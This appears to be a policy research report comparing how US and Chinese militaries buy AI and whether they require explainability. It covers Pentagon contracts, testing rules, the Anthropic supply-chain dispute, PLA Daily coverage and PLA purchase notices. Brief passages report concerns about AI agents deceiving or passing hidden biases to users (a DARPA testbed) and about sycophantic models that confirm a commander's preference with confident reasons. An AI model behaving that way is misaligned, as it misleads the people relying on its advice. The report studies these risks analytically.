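One of the four Pentagon purchases was Maven, the most prominent US targeting program, which analyzes imagery to identify potential targets for people to assess. Officials told GAO that the Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities as fast as possible. They then found that they could not hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables, and have since been adding metrics and model-performance requirements ahead of follow-on contracts. If Maven began without enforceable requirements for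 performance, its early contracts probably had none for explanation, which is harder to specify.

The choice of contract can also limit what a buyer can require. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency, a civilian agency, saved time by using an existing contract to buy a generative AI tool for disaster planning, but its terms did not let them require vendor testing after the award. A military program that buys a model through someone else's contract could similarly be unable to require explanations. GAO also found that vendors sometimes offer AI features that no requirement called for, so the buyer may have specified nothing about them.

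### What solicitations ask for

The clearest recent demand for evidence about people and AI working together came from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. On March 11, 2026, DIU and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for an "evaluation harness", a common system for testing any vendor's AI. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'* (2026) reports that the program is called MYSTIC DEPOT and that the government intends to use the harness across multiple programs.

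The notice requires the harness to let experts assess people's workload, the system's ease of use and mission success "across human-only, AI-only, and human-AI team scenarios". The reason, quoted in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026), is that evaluators must find out whether human-AI teams "achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone".

This comparison could reveal automation bias directly. Suppose a test shows officers 100 logging trucks that look like launchers. Officers working alone reject 85 of them, the recognizer alone rejects 70, and officers using the recognizer reject 75. The drop from 85 to 75 suggests that some officers are deferring to the recognizer's wrong labels. A test of the recognizer's accuracy alone would not detect this. The requirement does not call for another round in which the screen also shows the recognizer's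 reasons, which would show whether explanations help.

According to Peck, the notice calls for results in a form that is "easily understood and can be acted upon by decision makers". This requirement covers test reports, so it would help a commander decide whether to field the recognizer but would not give the officer a reason for an individual label.

How much the team requirement affects who wins depends on how the Defense Innovation Unit scores bids. Its general rules, *Commercial Solutions Opening* (2026), took effect two days after the notice. Under these rules, a company first submits a short brief, which officials judge on relevance to the notice, originality and technical merit. Companies that do well may then pitch, and officials then also consider the company's viability, a rough price, the schedule and the effect of its claims to data rights. The general criteria include neither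 explanation nor human-machine teaming, though individual notices may add their own criteria. Unless this notice did, a bidder's plan for team tests would count mainly toward relevance and technical merit, with no fixed number of points.

Under the rules, an idea in a notice can become an obligation through the statement of work, which lists the tasks and deliverables. Companies that succeed at the pitch may be invited to write a full proposal, which must include this statement. The vendor drafts it, and a government agreements officer negotiates the terms. If nobody insists on the team tests at that stage, the contract may not require them.

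MYSTIC DEPOT is a purchase of testing equipment. It places duties on the company that builds the test harness, but not yet on the companies whose models are tested with it. Those companies would be affected only if program offices set a passing mark for human-AI teams and refused models that missed it. The solicitation calls for benchmarks with scoring criteria, baselines and "gaming resistance", which would help in setting such a mark, but someone would still have to set it for each mission.

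Other public notices are vaguer or further from a purchase. DIU's Thunderforge solicitation, for generative AI to help staff write joint operational plans, cites the need to speed up planning "while maintaining rigor and human judgment", according to Defense Daily's *DoD Wants Generative AI Solutions To Aid Joint Planning*. That phrase describes an aim that a bidder could satisfy by saying that a planner approves the final draft. In February 2026 the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEVV) Capability Request for Information* (2026) gave companies one week to suggest ways of testing AI for reliability and trustworthiness, but a request for information does not commit the agency to buy anything.

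In a call for a research testbed, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) cites concern that AI agents may pass hidden biases to their users and impair their judgment. The project would place agents in a simulated market to see how they adapt, collaborate or deceive. The Air Force has tried human-machine teams in exercises near Las Vegas. One exercise, on choosing the aircraft and weapon for a given target, showed the AI's promise but also limits in its processing, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Such research and exercises can produce the measures that a contract needs, but they do not oblige a vendor to meet them.

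### Test rules and testers

Testing rules have more force than the toolkit. Courtney reports that the Pentagon's manual on operational testing of AI-enabled systems, DoDM 5000.101, requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. The government therefore cannot test the launcher recognizer on the desert images the vendor used to train it. Testers with their own footage of wooded valleys have a fair chance of discovering that the model learned to respond to sand.

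The manual also uses data cards, which document what a dataset contains. Courtney complains that no binding standard governs how the services structure these cards or label their data, so one service may have to reformat its data before it can test another's model. This is a traceability problem, because if the Army labels a vehicle by model and the Navy labels it only as "truck", testers in one service may learn very little from the other's record of the recognizer's errors.

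Pentagon testers increasingly use the term "assurance case" for a structured argument, backed by test evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough for particular conditions. An assurance case could include proof that officers catch the recognizer's mistakes. But each service's test authority decides what evidence is sufficient, including sample sizes and the hostile conditions a system must withstand. A vendor might therefore have to run a demanding operator trial for one service and none for another, even when the two systems do similar work.

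Enforcing these requirements takes staff, which the Pentagon has reduced. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, said that the department had halved the size of its operational testing office. In the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks*, she argues that the cut signals much faster adoption without the rigorous processes in place since the 1980s. The office, which issued the manual on testing AI, also faces a proposed budget cut that suggests the same shift.

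Khlaaf was responding to the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with four leading commercial AI companies, which GAO reports were worth up to $200 million each. The Pentagon used "other transaction" agreements, which mostly fall outside the federal acquisition rules. These attract companies that dislike government accounting and intellectual property terms, but GAO has found that they risk reducing accountability and transparency. Khlaaf also pointed out that testing and risk assessment usually take far longer than these contracts' timescales.

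### The January 2026 strategy

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the military to become an "AI-first" force. The strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026) sets up seven fast-moving projects, including one on AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". It states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning that delay may do more harm than a system that does not behave quite as intended.

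The memorandum's most concrete rule for buyers is "model parity". The CDAO must arrange for vendors' latest models to be available to the forces within 30 days of public release, and this is to be "a primary procurement criterion", so speed of delivery will count when vendors compete for contracts. The memorandum has no similar criterion for explanations. Its closest provision is a promise of "interpretable results" from Project Grant, which concerns deterrence.

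The 30-day rule is hard to reconcile with existing checks. Courtney finds that all three services routinely need three to six months or longer just to authorize software for use on their networks. That process concerns security and does not test whether operators understand a model. A trial comparing officers with and without explanations would have to fit into the same 30 days or happen after the model is in use.

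Frequent replacement also makes it harder for users to judge how much to trust a model. A planning officer may learn over several weeks that a language model invents road names but gets distances right. The next version may get road names right but distances wrong, making the officer's experience a poor guide. Wood's argument that users need training more than explanations depends on a system staying the same long enough for them to learn how it behaves. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes overall, which is the best argument for the parity rule, but the remaining mistakes can be harder to anticipate.

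The memorandum lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas in which the department must eliminate "blockers". A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that do not come from statute, which could include toolkit commitments and the parts of the test manual that go beyond the law. The memorandum still calls for testing, through continuous field experiments with feedback from operators within days. These experiments could reveal practical problems that a laboratory would miss, but they also leave people in the field to find faults that independent testers might have caught earlier.

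The CDAO must track how fast projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. The usage and mission figures will largely guide future funding. An officer who ignores a bad recommendation lowers the usage figure. Unless the mission figure accounts for the mistake the officer avoided, a program has a reason to encourage reliance on AI even where caution would be wiser.

### The fiscal 2026 defense act

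Congress had set some binding requirements three weeks earlier in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive the act's provisions because they are statutory. Courtney summarizes those that relate to AI acquisition.

| Section | What the Pentagon must do |
|---|---|
| 1512 | Write a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity and governance of AI within 180 days |
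| 1513 | Create a risk-based framework for the cyber and physical security of AI technologies |
| 1515 | Add AI to mandatory cybersecurity training |
| 1533 | Set up a team by June 2026 to assess and oversee AI models, and have it write a department-wide assessment framework |
| 1534 | Provide AI "sandbox" environments, where staff can try out systems in isolation |
| 1535 | Establish an AI Futures Steering Committee |

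Most of this concerns security, such as protection against attackers who tamper with a model or extract data from it. Section 1533 offers the best opportunity to address explainability. The assessment framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and "principles for the ethical use of AI". The team could use it to require human-AI team tests, or to define the 2020 principle "traceable" in measurable terms. But it could also write a framework that focuses on accuracy and security and repeats the ethical principles only in general terms. No provision in Courtney's summary mentions explanations for operators.

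### "Any lawful use" and the Anthropic dispute

The January memorandum also changes what the Pentagon means by responsible AI. It directs the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. LexBlog reports that Hegseth defined responsible AI in a speech that month as "objectively truthful AI capabilities employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department. The 2020 principles include legal use, but also traceability and an appropriate understanding of the technology.

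According to Thompson Hine's *Government Increases Compliance Obligations for Contractors Providing or Using AI*, a related federal contract clause gives the government a broad, irrevocable license to use a contractor's AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The clause does not define that phrase. If the system belongs to another company, the contractor is also responsible for that company's compliance.

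Limits on how a buyer may use a model are separate from explanation requirements, which govern what the model must show its user. The Pentagon could buy a model for any lawful use and still require it to give reasons for each recommendation, and a vendor could forbid the use of its model in autonomous weapons even if the model explains nothing. The two kinds of rule overlap only where a vendor's terms require a person to review the model's output. The new language would remove that requirement wherever the law does not already impose it.

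In contract talks in February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use the company's AI for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department replied that it did not intend to do either and that it follows the law, so Anthropic should permit all lawful uses, GovConWire reports. Anthropic refused to give up its limits, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that the department made deals with other AI firms that appear to give it more control, but had trouble removing Claude from mission-critical systems. Anthropic's models had been the first of their kind on classified military networks.

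Courts have split over the designation. Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin in California ruled on August 27 that the Pentagon may stop buying Claude but may not punish Anthropic for refusing its terms. On September 25, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

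The government's argument about one company applies to any vendor that trains and updates a model, because the vendor can change how the model behaves without the buyer noticing. Explaining a single output gives little protection, since an altered model can also produce plausible reasons. Version records, access for auditors and independent tests after every update would address the risk more directly, and the toolkit already includes questions about the first two. The Pentagon instead excluded the company. Under its parity rule, it also asks the remaining vendors for new models within 30 days, so it depends more on their updates than before and has less time to examine each one.

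The department has shown that it can make demands about model behavior. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes records of its dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the department asked OpenAI for a system that would turn down fewer requests. In October the Pentagon's head of contracting policy sent acquisition leaders guidance on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in AI purchases, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). A demand for explanations could also reach contracting officers across the department through such guidance.

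### Has a missing explanation stopped a purchase?

No documented case has been found in which the Pentagon refused, delayed or changed a purchase because a system could not explain its outputs. The known refusals and changes had other causes. GAO reports that Army officials rejected a proposal for AI-assisted targeting on the XM-30 combat vehicle because the license would have cost around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total. Maven's managers tightened their contracts because they could not hold vendors to their deliverables. Anthropic lost its position over limits on how its AI could be used.

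A program manager could still have rejected a recognizer because officers could not check its labels, without leaving a public record. GAO examined only four Pentagon purchases in depth, from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. It also found that the department's policies do not require officials to record lessons from AI acquisitions, even discontinued ones, so the manager would have had no duty to tell the next buyer.

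## How do Chinese military writers discuss explainability and command?

Chinese military writers have warned for years that AI systems are hard to explain, and they insist that a human commander must make the final decision. The warnings about explainability appear mainly in academic journals, while the commander's authority is a constant theme of the PLA's official newspaper. Neither the journal articles nor the newspaper coverage obliges suppliers to provide explanations or units to use them. Directive 3000.09 appears to have no public Chinese counterpart, so researchers have to infer the PLA's views from texts that differ greatly in authority.

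### What different Chinese texts can prove

Regulations and plans from the Communist Party's leaders or the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the PLA, carry the most authority because units must obey them. Few public ones cover how people should use AI. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, notes that the five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 directed the military to speed up "intelligentization", the PLA's term for modernizing its forces with AI and related technologies. But the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare, and Bresnick considers the vagueness of the term deliberate. Such plans show that leaders want the PLA to adopt AI, but not what a commander must know about a system before relying on it.

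Nothing appears in PLA Daily, the commission's official newspaper, without institutional authorization, according to Lim (2026) in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*. An argument that recurs there for years is therefore good evidence of the PLA's chosen public position, but poor evidence of what officers privately believe or of what they do in a command post. The RAND study *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) cautions that news media may leave out weaknesses the party finds inconvenient, so when PLA Daily does admit a problem with AI, the admission deserves some weight. A single signed article deserves less, even if a general wrote it. Major General Zeng Haiqing's claim that intelligent combat systems can "see, understand, learn, and think", for example, expresses one officer's enthusiasm.

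Engineers and officers write for one another in the journals of military academies and defense companies. Bresnick thinks they are unlikely to deliberately mislead Chinese colleagues about technology, but they may not know about the newest systems or be free to discuss them. Censors and the writers' own caution also affect what gets published. A journal article shows that someone in the field holds a view and that the editors were willing to print it. PLA purchase notices are better evidence of what the military wants to buy, and diplomatic papers are better evidence of what the Chinese government wants other governments to hear.

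### Complaints about the black box, 2020 to 2022

Bresnick's account of what Chinese experts wrote about explainability is the most detailed, but it is now partly out of date. Bresnick searched a large Chinese academic database for articles from 2020 to 2022 whose titles or abstracts paired words such as "weapon", "deterrence" or "strategic stability" with "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". Bresnick removed irrelevant results, read the remaining 130 articles in full, and concentrated on the 59 that discussed barriers to developing or fielding military AI.

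Of those 59 articles, 20 came from authors at the PLA or its academies, 16 from the defense industry and 12 from universities outside the PLA. The other 11 listed other affiliations or none. More than three-quarters appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defense industry or other government bodies. None of the search terms referred to explanation or trust, so the authors who complained about explainability raised the subject themselves.

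The study includes a table with examples of their concerns, grouped by property. Explainability has eight entries, the most of any, compared with four for predictability, three for reliability and two for controllability. Bresnick chose these as examples, so the numbers don't show how many authors shared each concern. According to one entry, explainability is a main bottleneck in AI development. Others cover the "black-box problem" of machine learning, or the weaker trust and hidden dangers that result from poor explainability when people apply AI. Another entry concerns nuclear command and early warning, where a false alarm that nobody can check could be catastrophic.

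Some Chinese military writers also feared that commanders would not trust recommendations that came without explanations. Bresnick concludes that soldiers who distrust a system may use it badly or not at all. Explainability is then partly a condition for getting officers to use software the PLA has already decided to acquire, and less a reason to withhold that software. But some of the same literature warns of overreliance and automation bias. An explanation that only made officers more confident would reduce distrust but worsen overreliance.

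Testing could reveal whether explanations have this effect. The Chinese writers agreed that testing was essential for trust, but they complained about high costs and missing standards, and pointed out that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation. Some called for testing standards for human-machine teaming. The Pentagon's solicitation for an evaluation harness later made a similar request, asking for comparisons of people, AI and the two together. Without a standard, a Chinese program manager who wanted evidence that officers could catch a recognizer's mistakes would have had to design the test.

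Openly criticizing the PLA can damage a career, so in some of this literature Bresnick treated recommendations for future research as evidence of present shortcomings. This is reasonable, but it may overstate the problem, since engineers may recommend research on explainable AI simply because they hope to do it. Only about a third of the 59 articles came from PLA authors. The articles predate the wide use of language models, so their complaints mostly concern programs that classify images, guide weapons or control drones.

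### What later writers worry about

Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in PLA Daily, other news media and 16 journals. Most describe how AI can speed up the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. When the writers consider AI's risks, they discuss its mistakes more than the difficulty of seeing how it works. They worry about hallucinations, in which a model produces false information that looks genuine, and about "information cocoons", in which a system's suggestions lead users to overlook other sources and explanations. Some also fear that AI will make errors so unlike human ones that officers won't think to look for them.

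Of these errors, an explanation would help more with invented evidence than with a cocoon, which consists of what the system leaves out. An officer who tries to open the intercepted radio signal behind a recommendation may discover that the signal doesn't exist. But a planning tool could give accurate reasons for each of three options and never mention a fourth, and a commander who checked every reason would still miss it.

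Several proposed remedies concern the people who use AI. Wang and colleagues cite a PLA Daily article that compared AI to a violin, whose quality matters less than the player's skill. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argued that because a model can't take responsibility, its users must ask suitable questions, understand its limits and set up clear lines of accountability. Other writers proposed standard AI courses and a library of examples of people and machines working together. Wood makes a similar case for training. Researchers also want software to present its options in ways that help officers choose, for example by adapting them to the stage of the decision or the level of uncertainty.

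Engineers have meanwhile continued to work on explainability. In *A Manned/Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Cooperative Interpretable Method for Intelligent Air Combat*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say that pilots can't easily understand or trust a drone that learned its tactics by trial and error. Their method finds the key decision points in a stretch of the drone's flight. It then uses Shapley values, a game theory technique for dividing credit among contributors, to estimate how much each input mattered at those points. If the drone suddenly turned toward an enemy aircraft, for instance, the pilot might learn that the enemy's distance mattered a great deal and its altitude hardly at all. The team also changed the inputs to the drone's model and reports that this made the model easier to interpret without reducing its performance.

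*Optimizing Air Defense and Missile Defense Strategies with Explainable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yang and Huang, 2025) describes similar work on air defense, in which one network ranks incoming targets and another decides on interceptions. An added module combines heatmaps with simplified stand-in models, and its signals are fed back into the system's training. The explanations therefore help shape the algorithm as well as giving a human reader some grounds for its choices. Marijan's caution about stand-in models applies here too. Most of the researchers on the two teams work at universities, and the drone research received money from China's National Natural Science Foundation. Their papers show that Chinese engineers take the black box seriously as a research problem, but not that the PLA requires a solution before it accepts a system.

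Most of the writers Bresnick cites thought that AI could upset strategic stability, for example by encouraging preemptive strikes, whereas Wang and colleagues found relatively little PLA research on escalation. The difference may come from the samples, since Bresnick searched for "strategic stability" and "deterrence" by name, while Wang and colleagues drew on many engineering journals, such as *Tactical Missile Technology*. It could also mean that the PLA has lost interest in the danger, though Wang and colleagues point out that the PLA may keep sensitive discussions in classified publications.

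The most recent warning is a June 2026 PLA Daily article on the "dangers of AI sycophancy", the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is plainly wrong. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, a South China Morning Post report by Liu, quotes the article as calling this a "severe threat" as the military relies more on automated systems. The PLA Daily article attributes the problem to how developers train models and to user feedback. It warns that a sycophantic model may distort assessments and ignore alternatives to confirm a commander's existing choice, leading to miscalculation, losses and collateral damage.

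A sycophantic model is a harder problem for explainability than a black box. Suppose a commander who favors landing on a northern beach asks a language model to compare it with a southern one. The model might play down the minefield in the north and then justify its advice in clear, confident prose. This would satisfy a rule that required reasons, but the reasons would make the commander more confident in a bad plan. A tester could expose the bias by asking the model the same question twice, once as a commander who prefers the north and once as one who prefers the south, and checking whether the advice changes.

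PLA Daily also publishes much more enthusiastic articles about AI. Liu reports in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* that the newspaper's commentary on the American and Israeli campaign against Iran urged the PLA to integrate AI faster and said AI-driven warfare was at a "turning point". The newspaper treats AI adoption as inevitable, and its warning about flattery was part of a discussion about how to adopt AI well.

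### How often PLA Daily affirms the commander's authority

Lim measured how often PLA Daily reserves the final decision for a person, using a collection of more than 145,000 articles from January 2018 to June 2026. About 57,000 of them deal with AI, command or party control. Lim counted an article as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave a person, not a machine, the final decision or responsibility for it. The table compares these articles with others on AI.

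| PLA Daily articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6-fold |
| Link AI to command | – | – | roughly threefold |
| Affirm the commander's final authority over AI | 45 | 153 | 3.4-fold |
| Link AI to training data or data quality | 9 | 77 | 8.6-fold |

Lim emphasizes that articles affirming the commander's authority rose from 45 to 153, and rightly observes that growing enthusiasm for AI has not displaced this message. But articles linking AI to command also roughly tripled. If they exactly tripled, the share with this message grew by only about an eighth in seven years, and even that small rise is uncertain because Lim's threefold figure is approximate. The numbers therefore don't show that the PLA became much more anxious to keep people in charge. Articles on data quality grew far faster than AI coverage as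 a whole, although from a very low base.

The argument in the articles hardly changed. A 2018 article called the human the "leading factor" in war, and a 2025 article argued that AI can't settle who holds command and responsibility, because only a human commander can bear the risks of war. Writers in the newspaper accept that AI may process information and generate options, and that commanders may delegate some autonomy to machines as long as the commanders can still intervene.

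Lim found the articles by searching their full text for keywords and nearby phrases. Nobody classified them by hand, so a passing remark counts as much as a full-page argument, and an article that expresses the idea in unusual words may be missed. One of the qualifying phrases, "human-in-the-loop", could also appear in a description of American weapons. Lim presents the figures as a measure of how often the paper frames the subject in a certain way, not as a close reading of each article.

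Lim's count also measures authority, which is different from understanding. In the launcher case, a PLA officer could have full authority over the strike while seeing only a box, a label and "90 percent". Lim would count an article that said the officer decides, even if it didn't mention the reasons for the label.

### Does AI make up for weak officers?

American researchers have suggested that Chinese leaders want AI partly because they distrust the people who would use it. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 PLA purchase notices from 2023 and 2024. Its summary states as fact that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps, but its conclusions say only that the PLA "may be" particularly interested in them for this reason. *China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and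 McFaul, 2026), an article in Foreign Affairs, says that China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command and that the PLA "may be tempted" to use AI as an alternative to weak, inexperienced officers.

Lim found almost no support in PLA Daily for replacing commanders with AI. Its writers consistently describe AI as an assistant and the commander as irreplaceable. Lim argues that if AI is taking over from weakened commanders, the leadership is imposing this on an institution that has publicly rejected it.

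Neither kind of evidence establishes the PLA's motive. A purchase notice for planning software shows that the PLA wants the software, but a military with excellent officers might also want it, to plan faster. PLA Daily would be unlikely to announce that the leadership intended to bypass its own officers. The PLA's self-criticism is firmer evidence that it considers its officers weak. Wang and colleagues describe its long-standing "five incapables" complaint that officers often struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make operational decisions, deploy forces and handle surprises. Decision-support software might offer advice on all five tasks.

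The two sides are also partly arguing about different things. Lim's articles concern who holds authority, while Probasco and colleagues focus on who supplies the judgment. A weak commander could sign every order and still follow the software every time. That would formally satisfy PLA Daily's rule, but the machine would have replaced the commander in practice. Blanchard and Bruun describe this kind of passive approver. An inexperienced officer is especially likely to become one, and also has the least knowledge with which to judge an explanation. If the software recommends holding back a reserve brigade because the enemy may attack from the flank, a veteran may notice that the ground there is too soft for tanks, while a novice may find the reason convincing.

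Recent purges have made the shortage of experienced commanders worse. In January 2026 China's defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. Lim describes them as the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. By August the commission's only remaining members were Xi Jinping and Zhang Shengmin, who made his career in discipline inspection. Lim also cites an estimate that permanent appointees held barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts. Lim attributes both the purges and the turn to AI to Xi's distrust of his commanders. That link is plausible but unproven, and the purchase notices show that the PLA was seeking decision-support software before the January announcement.

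The purges may also damage the information that the software uses. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a reason to report good news. Lim notes that the commission's own disciplinary regulations of late 2025 warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". These warnings are strong evidence that the leadership knows about misreporting. A planning system might recommend a brigade for an assault because 95 percent of its vehicles are listed as ready. A commander who asks for the source would find the brigade's own report, which matches the system's explanation. But if the brigade inflated the figure, the advice is still wrong. Target recognizers that work from radar or camera data are less exposed to this problem.

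PLA Daily has published about 340 articles that link AI to the quality or management of data, but Lim found none that connects the pressure on officers to misreport with the data that military AI would use. Lim concedes that open sources can't show whether nobody has made the connection or nobody can print it because doing so would mean blaming Xi's own campaign. Lim also doesn't document a PLA system that has failed because of misreported data, so the danger remains an inference from how such systems work.

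### Why the PLA might want explanations

Party control gives Chinese leaders one reason to want AI systems that explain their advice. The PLA serves the Communist Party, and headquarters may want to check that a system's advice follows superiors' intent. Kania (2025), in *Command Confrontation*, describes an approach to command that is unified and centralized at the strategic level but recognizes that commanders need room for "subjective initiative" on an uncertain battlefield. Under this approach, an explanation could be as useful to headquarters as to the officer using the system. If a planning tool recommended that a brigade withdraw, for example, headquarters could see whether the tool had given too little weight to an order to hold a town.

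There is little direct evidence that the PLA seeks explanations for this purpose. Wang and colleagues found no PLA articles specifically about developing "politically reliable" AI, even though civilian departments have introduced rules on AI-generated content, including penalties for output that defames the PLA. They suggest the PLA may assume its systems are politically reliable. In PLA Daily, defenses of human command use operational language more than 20 times as often as the language of party control, although Lim warns that operational arguments can also serve political ends. American rules on military AI contain no comparable duty to a political party, and the purpose of the directive's clause on explanation is safety and security.

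Accountability is a more visible theme in Chinese writing. If only a commander can bear responsibility for a decision, the commander has good reason to ask what the decision is based on. But the same principle can make explanations seem unnecessary, because the commander takes the blame whether or not the software provided reasons, and the principle places no duty on the supplier. An officer who fears an investigation might also value an explanation mainly as protection, and prefer software that produces respectable reasons to software that reports uncertainty.

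US policy also holds commanders responsible, but they are accountable through the law of war and, at times, public questions from Congress, as after the strike on the school in Minab. PLA Daily argues more from the nature of command, saying that a machine can't be held responsible for a war. Chinese experts do discuss law and ethics, and some of the writers Bresnick studied worried that AI can't tell combatants from civilians, but these concerns are less prominent in the newspaper's case for human command.

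Fear of losing control gives the PLA another reason to want explanations. Bresnick found that the journal authors worried about predictability and, perhaps above all, controllability, because a system that escaped control could escalate a conflict. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) reports that Chinese analysts also worry that neither side in a crisis can predict what the other's black-box systems will do or why. Explanations of China's own systems could help its leaders foresee how those systems would react, but they would not reassure Washington unless Beijing shared them, and militaries are reluctant to show rivals how their targeting software works.

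The American rules on deactivation and on limits of time and place address the same fear, and they can work without an explanation of the system's outputs. Chinese writers emphasize war between great powers more, though the difference probably looks larger than it is because Bresnick searched for "strategic stability."

*China's AI Arsenal*, by Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, draws a sharper contrast between the American requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by trained and experienced people and the PLA's temptation to rely on machines. This compares an American rule with a forecast of Chinese behavior. The American rule is much closer to PLA Daily's position, since both reserve authority for people and neither entitles an officer to the reasons for a recommendation. But American programs must follow the directive, whereas an article in PLA Daily gives a Chinese program office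 no specific requirement to meet.

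## Do Chinese purchase documents ask for explainable systems?

No PLA purchase document is publicly known to make explainability a condition for accepting an AI system. The largest study of the PLA's requests for AI reports no requirement for explanations, operator trust or human approval. A few Chinese-language notices from a PLA university contain terms on source code, test reports and approved hardware, and one describes displays that help users understand results. These sources provide some evidence about the PLA's experimental software but very little about its major weapons, which it presumably buys through classified programs.

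### How the PLA buys AI

The PLA invites bids through four kinds of document: procurement announcements, early notices of what it intends to buy, requests for quotations and open tenders. Probasco and colleagues call all four RFPs. They think the PLA publishes them partly to reach companies outside the traditional defense industry, which would explain why some are surprisingly frank about sensitive subjects such as tracking satellites. Their collection contains no classified documents, and they found no requests for major weapon systems in it. Such notices might therefore include an experiment in matching satellite images, but probably never a recognizer for a new missile.

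Award notices name the winning bidders, so they give some idea of who does the work. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) analyzes 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. According to CSET, the Georgetown University research center that published the study, long-established defense suppliers lead, but newer vendors and research institutions also matter. Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China's army to rival the US* reports that 1,560 organizations won at least one award and 338 won repeatedly. Nontraditional vendors, which are counted separately from state-owned enterprises and research institutions, won 764 contracts.

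The government encourages this mix through a policy called military-civil fusion, partly because the state conglomerates have struggled to develop the necessary technology. The policy also affects how much detail a notice needs. A conglomerate that has supplied the same command for decades may know what its officers want to see on a screen, but a company that has only sold image recognition to shops or city governments would have to learn this from the contract. Many notices require three years of operation, which excludes the youngest companies, although the PLA has also requested models from DeepSeek, founded in 2023.

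### What the PLA asked for in 2023 and 2024

Probasco and colleagues built their collection of more than 9,000 RFPs by searching a larger set of PLA procurement documents with keywords and a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The model also translated each AI-related document into English and extracted the project's details. The researchers checked some of this output by hand, then read a large share of the documents, looking for uses in command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting. They consulted the original Chinese for the documents they analyzed.

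Their definition of "AI-related" covers data collection and labeling, as well as hardware that may run AI, so the notices include requests for virtual-reality equipment and data management systems. Presumably far fewer than 9,000 of the notices concern software that would advise an officer. The researchers also left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later reports, although human control is especially important for these machines.

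For decision support, the PLA wanted tools that would gather news, social media and business data to predict unrest, political tension and natural disasters. It also wanted tools for planning and for passing information about targets between units. The table gives examples from the study. Its last column is an inference about what an officer would need in order to check the output, and the study does not report that the PLA asked for these things.

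| Purpose | What the PLA requested | What an officer would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Predictions of how certain types of events will develop | The reports behind the forecast, and the system's record on similar events |
| Combining intelligence | Automatic matching of reports from several sources by target location | The original reports, with their times and positions |
| Recognizing people | Detection of people in camouflage | The part of the image behind the label, and examples of past false alarms |
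| Controlling aircraft | Simultaneous control of more than 80 airborne systems over more than 200 miles | A brief account of which aircraft had changed task, and why |
| Assessing damage | Measurement of structural damage from panoramic drone images | Images from before and after the strike |

Most of the targeting requests concerned finding, identifying and tracking targets, which is the recognizer's task in the launcher case. The PLA wanted to combine data from many sensors to follow ships, and to recognize submarines from sonar. Suppose such software merges a radar contact with a satellite photograph taken an hour earlier. An officer who sees both times may notice that they could show two different ships, which the merged track alone would give no reason to suspect.

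Other requests were for technology to help missiles distinguish targets from background clutter, where an explanation could help only engineers and testers. It is also unclear how many of the requests concern weapons. The researchers note that the Chinese word 目标 ("target") can mean any object a sensor is supposed to detect, and some of the notices about objects in space are very short.

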